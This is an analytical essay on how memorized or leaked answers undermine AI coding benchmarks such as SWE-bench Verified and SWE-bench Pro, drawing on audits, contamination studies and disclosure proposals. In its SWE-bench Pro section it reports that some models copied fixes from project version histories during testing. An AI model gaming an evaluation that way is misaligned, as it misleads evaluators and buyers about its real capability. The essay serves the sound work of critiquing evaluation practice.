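Some developers already report scores that leave out problems the model may have memorized. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), which introduces a newer set of programming tests, Anthropic screened three versions of the coding test SWE-bench for signs of memorization when it released Claude Opus 4.7, and excluded the flagged problems from its headline results. Outsiders have to trust that screening, but they can do some of their own by testing what a model remembers. For *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), experts split each problem description in one version of SWE-bench into pieces and revealed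 them to the model one at a time, before showing it any of the project's code. They recorded whether the model could name the affected files, explain the fix or reproduce the actual code. This test measures the model's exposure to the answers, but not how many points that exposure added to its score.

The first argument therefore succeeds against only some scores. If a credible search has identified the leaked items and plenty of clean ones remain, rejecting the whole score discards good evidence. If the developer publishes no breakdown of leaked and clean items, readers can't put a limit on the possible inflation, and they are right to ignore the score as evidence that the model is at least that capable. Even then, the official could use a low score as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, since leaked answers rarely make a model look weaker.

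*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The publisher would have to provide this trail, including checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset. The rule rejects undocumented scores, as the strict view does, but accepts a contaminated score if the developer documents it.

### How SWE-bench Verified acquired new uses

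The second argument is that a contaminated score may be good enough to support one claim, but people will soon use it to support another. The history of SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of AI programming, is the best evidence for this.

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, collects problems that programmers had already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the description of a problem and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. Hidden tests check whether the fix works and whether it has broken anything else. Many of these tests turned out to be unfair, so OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the problems. In August 2024 it published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that had passed the review.

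OpenAI wanted the test for its Preparedness Framework, its policy for monitoring severe risks from its models. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the ability to do software engineering unaided was a key part of the framework's "Medium" risk level for model autonomy. The original test made models look weaker than they were. With the best supporting software, GPT-4o solved 16% of the original problems and 33.2% of the verified ones. The announcement also warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen the problems. This fault was tolerable for ruling out a risk, because leaked fixes would make a model look more dangerous than it was.

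People soon relied on the same score for claims that leaked fixes do undermine. Announcements of new models routinely included it, and readers took it as a measure of progress. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* notes that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI regularly cited it to promote their models. Ganhotra says that companies use coding scores to decide which tools to buy. OpenAI had itself presented the test as a measure of real-world programming, so these uses were not misunderstandings.

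By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures, OpenAI examined 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of these problems had serious flaws.

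In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One test requires a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features outside the description. One of these problems came from a fix for three separate faults, but its description covers only one.

About 82 problems, or 16% of the whole test, are flawed. If no model could solve them fairly, the highest score a model could fairly earn would be about 84%, even if every problem that OpenAI didn't examine was sound. Epoch AI had given a lower estimate, that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed. On OpenAI's figures, a model that scored 80.9% had little left to gain except on problems where the easiest way to pass was to know the original fix.

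Models had memorized some of the fixes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called "edit_only", which the description doesn't ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that this parameter was added around version 4.1 of the software. To search more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns, trying different approaches. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems, and Gemini needed only a problem's identification code to do so.

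OpenAI concluded that higher scores on the test no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real-world software development and increasingly reflected how much of the test a model had seen in training. It stopped reporting the score and advised other developers to do the same.

The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that nobody could tell what the last few points meant. The 31 nearly impossible problems make up 6.2% of the test, about the size of the six-month rise, but OpenAI doesn't say how many of them earlier models had also solved. It also doesn't estimate how many problems each model had memorized. The questioning shows that the models had seen some of the problems, but it doesn't show how much this had raised their scores.

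*BenchChecker* (2026) roughly estimates how much leaked answers inflate scores by excluding the problems it identified as contaminated. Without those problems, the ten best entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard lost at most 11.8% of their scores. At that rate, a score of 80.9% would fall to about 71%, still more than twice GPT-4o's score in 2024. Unless the method missed most of the leaked problems, memorized answers explain less than half of the rise since then.

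All ten entries lost more than 20% of their scores on problems that would take a programmer one to four hours, but less than 10% on quicker ones. *BenchChecker* attributes the difference to heavier reliance on memory when problems are hard. However, SWE-bench Verified has only 45 problems that take more than an hour, so for a model that solves half of them, a fifth of the score is four or five problems. The results for Multi-SWE-bench, a similar test in other programming languages, are more worrying, because its leading entries lost up to 55.9%.

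A strict rule would have excluded SWE-bench Verified at its launch, when OpenAI already expected contamination. That would have avoided the confusion of early 2026 but discarded what OpenAI describes as a strong signal of progress in the test's early days. Sanmi Koyejo distinguishes scores that guide development from scores that certify readiness. The SWE-bench Verified score was a reasonable guide while models were improving from 33% to 70%, but a poor one when they differed by a few points near the ceiling.

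### Whether passing solutions were usable

A buyer who relied on SWE-bench Verified also assumed that a fix that passed the tests was good enough to use. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reported that some fixes pass every test and are still wrong. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how often people would accept fixes that pass the tests.

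METR recruited four programmers who maintain three of the projects in the test. They reviewed 296 fixes by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing who or what had written each one. Reviewers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted. The reviewers accepted 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its fixes accepted would score 50%.

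After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still about 24 points below the automatic score on average. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests because they were badly written, broke other code, or didn't solve the problem. Acceptance also seemed to improve 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but METR considers this result shaky because it depends on which models are included.

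METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable fixes. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a fix after the first review. The reviewers also lacked the automatic checks they usually rely on. A buyer whose staff review and correct the model's work could get better results.

This gap arises because automatic tests and human reviewers apply different standards, so it would exist even on a completely new test with no leaked answers. Leaks may have made the gap look smaller, because a model that recalls the original fix is recalling code that the maintainers once accepted. The model may therefore do worse on a firm's own code than on these projects. METR did not check for this.

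*BenchChecker* estimates that removing contaminated problems would lower a score of 80% by at most about 9 points. Replacing the automatic tests with human review lowers it by 24. The studies used different models and problems, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Even so, they weaken the strict view, because a buyer who rejected every contaminated score and trusted every clean one would have avoided the smaller error but not the larger one.

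### The replacement was broken too

An examination board can cancel the results of a leaked exam because it can set another one. OpenAI likewise recommended a replacement benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI with 731 public problems. OpenAI had questioned models about it, and they remembered far less than they did of the benchmark it replaced. None reproduced a complete fix word for word.

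Other organizations adopted the test as well, so the new score had several uses almost from the start. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* announced that the nonprofit would use the test on its public dashboard, both to follow progress and to inform discussions of safety.

OpenAI later audited this test too and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 problems. AI agents then investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken. Human engineers, five to a problem, found 249 broken.

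| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro, public part |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 500 | 731 |
| Rise in the best score | 74.9% to 80.9% in six months | 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months |
| Flawed problems | At least 59.4% of the 138 examined | About 30% of the whole test |
| Signs of memory | Fixes or exact problem details from all three models | Rarer, and no complete fix |

Some flaws in SWE-bench Pro make it too easy, because the tests check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers gave this as the main fault for 9.4% of the problems. Most of the other flaws make it too hard, for example by requiring something that the description doesn't mention. These affect about a quarter of the problems, which should limit an honest score to about 75%. The best model scored 80.3%. It must therefore have passed some of these problems, by guessing the hidden requirement, by remembering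 it, or because the problem was less broken than the reviewers thought. OpenAI's figures don't distinguish these explanations.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole test, found that 15% to 24% of the problems were unsolvable. Some required the exact name the original programmer had given a piece of code, which a model could only have guessed or memorized. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories during the test. No search of training data would have found this leak.

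A rule against contaminated scores would have led developers to switch from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro, and they did switch. Rejecting a score loses little only if a better test is available, and the absence of memorized answers doesn't make a test better in other respects.

The second argument is right that nobody can limit a published score to supporting one claim. A company can quote the score in an advertisement despite a note about its intended use. On Messick's view of validity, which includes the consequences of using a test, foreseeable misuse counts against publishing a contaminated score as a headline result. But people put clean scores to new uses just as readily, so the remedy is to check the evidence again for each new use. OpenAI's decision to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified was sensible because the score could no longer support the claim that readers drew from it,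 but that decision didn't require a rule against every use of every contaminated score.

### Choosing the claim after the leak

The third argument is about incentives. If a score's validity depends on the claim it is used to support, a developer can always respond to a leak by switching to a claim that the leak doesn't undermine. Suppose a developer announces that a score of 80% proves its model can solve new programming problems, and someone then finds the test in the training data. The developer can reply that the score was only meant to predict performance on routine work, where recall is useful.

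A developer who can choose which claim to make can more easily defend a false one. Suppose the developer has five claims to choose from, all false, and each has a 20% chance of looking well supported by luck. If these chances are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one claim will look well supported.

*Benchmark Contamination*, by Johanna Angulo, Víctor Yeste and Hector Espinos-Morato (August 2026), proposes that earlier access to test material counts as contamination only when it lets a model reach the score by some route other than the capability claimed. This definition suits the buyer, since recalling a standard function is part of the capability the buyer is paying for. But it makes the problem worse, because a developer can turn a contaminated score into an uncontaminated one by changing only the claim. Defining contamination as the presence of test material in the training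 data avoids this, because that presence doesn't depend on what the developer claims.

The obvious reply is that developers should state the claim before they run the test. The STREAM standard partly addresses this. For full credit, McCaslin and colleagues require a report to state whether the developer registered its interpretation of the results in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party, to guard against developers changing their criteria afterwards.

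Registration is possible even for models that don't exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tried out its methods on 14 existing models. On March 25, 2026, the researchers registered their datasets, settings, thresholds and rules for deciding which future models would qualify. They then ran the registered analysis on the six qualifying models that came out afterwards, so they could not have adjusted the plan to suit those models. The example shows that the procedure works, but the researchers had no product to sell, so it doesn't show that companies will adopt it.

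Few companies seem to have done so. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results on 635 benchmarks, and its records contain no link to a registration for any of the benchmarks. This may be partly because the system gathers information from published documents and leaves registration to other databases. A more telling finding is that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so there were no other figures to check the developer's account against.

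### What developers would have to disclose

Stating the claim isn't enough if readers can't tell how the model might have got its answers. The form that *Benchmark Contamination* proposes for this purpose has four fields. The first gives results for separate groups of items, and the second describes the prompts, tools and computing time. The third covers controls against contamination, and the fourth says whether others can generate fresh items of the same kind. For the third field, the form distinguishes five ways in which answers can reach a model. The coding examples here are illustrations:

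| Type | What reaches the model | Example for a coding test |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item itself | The problem and its fix are in the training data |
| Derivative | The material behind the item | The discussion from which someone wrote the problem |
| Temporal | The later outcome | Release notes that describe the fix |
| Distributional | The general pattern | Thousands of similar problems |
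| Acquired | The answer, during the test | The model finds the fix in the project's history |

Keeping the test private prevents only the first type. For each type, the developer enters "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable" on the form. Allowing "unknown" is sensible because someone who tests another company's model can't inspect its training data and would otherwise have to guess or leave the field blank. The developer is also asked for a reason, so that readers can tell whether outsiders couldn't have known the answer, the tester didn't check, or the tester chose to withhold it.

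To see how much developers already disclose, the researchers had two outside coders apply a manual based on the form to 41 documents: 12 developers' reports on their own models, 20 papers that introduce benchmarks, and 9 reports by third parties. The coders looked at the first capability score in each document and judged whether the document fully reported, partly reported or omitted each of eight kinds of information. Three documents dropped out, and in the other 38, only 11% of the entries were fully reported and 60% were omitted. No document addressed all five types of contamination. None of the 12 developers' reports fully reported any of the eight kinds of information or mentioned any check for direct contamination of the score in question. A report that described such checks for a different benchmark would have received no credit, so these figures may understate what some developers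 do.

The coders often disagreed. Kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. For the eight kinds of information, kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, with a median of 0.21. When one coder repeated some of the work, kappa between the two attempts was 0.84, so carelessness is not the main explanation. Some of the low values are misleading. The coders agreed on 79% of documents about derivative contamination, but kappa was 0.00 because they marked almost every entry "absent" and chance alone would have produced about as much agreement. The disagreement about acquired answers was real, and in 10 of 18 disputed cases it was over whether the question applied to the test.

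Low agreement matters for the reply to the strict view because, if two trained readers can't agree on what a document discloses, a developer can claim to have met the standard and critics can plausibly deny it. The researchers argue that filling in the form should be easier than coding someone else's document, because developers know what they did. That is probably true, but nobody has tested it. The form makes omissions easy to notice, but the researchers accept that outsiders can't verify the entries, so a developer could still make false claims.

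The form also has no field for the capability claimed, although whether something counts as contamination depends on that claim. A developer could fill in all four fields and choose the claim afterwards. Adding a fifth field for the claim, dated before the test, would make the form work better.

The makers of benchmarks can do part of the work. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks with the help of 29 experts. They found that only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure. They recommend three precautions against contamination:

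- Build tests for contamination into the benchmark and run them.
- Hold back some items, so that later models can still face unseen ones.
- Check whether the source material, or anything similar, is already in common training data.

The second precaution, holding some items back, addresses the weakness of estimated performance gain by guaranteeing a clean subset even after every published item has leaked. The third addresses derivative contamination, which holding items back does not prevent.

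Bean and colleagues don't adopt the strict view. They think contamination has probably raised GSM8K scores over the years, since models do significantly worse on new questions of the same kind. But they still call the benchmark a generally valid test of school mathematics, and question only its use as a test of logical reasoning. That judgment is too generous for a model like ERNIE, which could recite 80% of the items, unless someone also tests the model on new questions.

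A developer can answer the third argument by stating its claim in advance, where others can check the date. This doesn't help with the many scores that developers have already published without stating a claim in advance. For those, readers can hold the developer to what it claimed when it announced the score. If the developer retreats to a narrower claim after a leak, that claim may well be true, but it needs its own evidence, such as a trial on the buyer's own tasks.
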